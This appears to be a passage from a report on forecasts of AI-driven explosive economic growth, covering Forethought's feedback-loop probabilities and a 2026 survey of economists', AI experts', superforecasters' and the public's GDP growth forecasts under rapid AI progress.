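Forethought estimates only the probability that each step in AI capability would come faster than the last once AI does all the work of improving AI. The 50 percent for software comes from an r of about 1.2 with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so the true value could well be above or below 1. The 65 percent for chip technology depends on how far r will fall from its historical value of 5 as engineers approach physical limits. The 80 percent for chip production is based on the assumption that robots can build chip factories and more robots, so that twice as many robots build at least twice as much.

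If the three loops were independent, and acceleration required at least one to be strong enough alone, the chance of acceleration would be about 97 percent. Forethought's 90 percent is lower because the same problems could weaken several loops at once. For example, more intelligence may not help much in fields that have to wait for experiments. Forethought calls the work a rough research note. Its estimates leave out regulation and other human obstacles, so it expects the overall probabilities to be lower.

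The forecasters' later statements mostly concern dates and model inputs, and do not replace these probabilities. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, a forum post, Erdil expects AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to transform economic growth, while Matthew Barnett expects 10 to 15. They disagree about how hard it is to build AI that can act independently over long periods. Erdil's date is still well before 2100, so it is consistent with the even odds from 2023. Davidson's work on the network model describes the conditions for an explosion but does not give a new probability.

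Charles Jones appears to have changed his mind more clearly. Almeida and colleagues quote him as calling artificial general intelligence "quite far-fetched" in 2022, but in his 2026 essay he takes the automation of almost all weak links seriously.

### What economists and AI experts expect

Davidson also cites an older survey in which every growth expert thought it at least 90 percent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100. He suspects they might have given faster growth a higher probability if someone had asked them explicitly about advanced AI.

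Karger, Kuusela and colleagues did ask about it in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast US growth both in general and under three scenarios for AI progress.

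In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. It does years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenario requires these capabilities to be as cheap and reliable as human work, but firms need not have adopted them yet. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average, and superforecasters gave it 12.6 percent.

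The table shows the median forecasts of yearly GDP growth. The last column gives the median of the respondents' own 10th and 90th percentiles.

| Group | 2045–2049, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress | Range for 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
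| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

No group's median forecast comes close to 10 percent growth, let alone 30 percent. Asking about advanced AI raised the forecasts, but by much less than Davidson's argument would imply. Some AI experts, however, forecast growth well above 10 percent.

The survey had no question about whether growth would keep accelerating. If we extend each group's two medians for rapid progress along a hyperbolic curve, as if the same feedback continued indefinitely, output becomes infinite around 2093 on the AI experts' figures and more than three centuries from now on the economists'. This is an illustration, not anyone's forecast, but it shows that 5 percent growth in the 2040s could still be the early part of an explosion.

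The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technologies spread slowly, as electricity and personal computers did. Slow adoption can explain low growth before 2030 but is a weaker explanation for the late 2040s, because in the rapid scenario the economists expect people to use generative AI in 62 percent of working hours by 2050.

Their other forecasts suggest that they expect people to keep essential tasks. In the rapid scenario, they expect 55 percent of adults to still be in the labour force in 2050 and workers to receive 45 percent of output.

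The size of the gain is also consistent with strong bottlenecks. Karger and colleagues calculate that GDP in 2050 is 25 percent higher under the economists' forecast for rapid progress than under their overall forecast. In Jones and Tonetti's example with σ = 0.3, infinitely productive cognitive work yields a gain of 19 to 78 percent. The 25 percent gain is near the bottom of that range, even though the rapid scenario also includes capable robots and much faster research.

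The sample is a reason for caution, since only about 3 percent of the economists and AI experts Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey. The economists who took part were younger and less often cited than those invited, though weighting the answers by experience and location made little difference. Between 11 and 21 percent of economists, depending on the question, also gave probabilities that contradicted each other.

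The survey also closed before AI systems proved major open conjectures in the autumn of 2026, so respondents might now consider rapid progress more likely. That alone would not bring them much closer to expecting explosive growth, because the median growth forecast for the late 2040s rises only from 2.5 to 3.5 percent even when rapid progress is assumed. Karger and colleagues find that economists disagree about long-run growth mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it will arrive.
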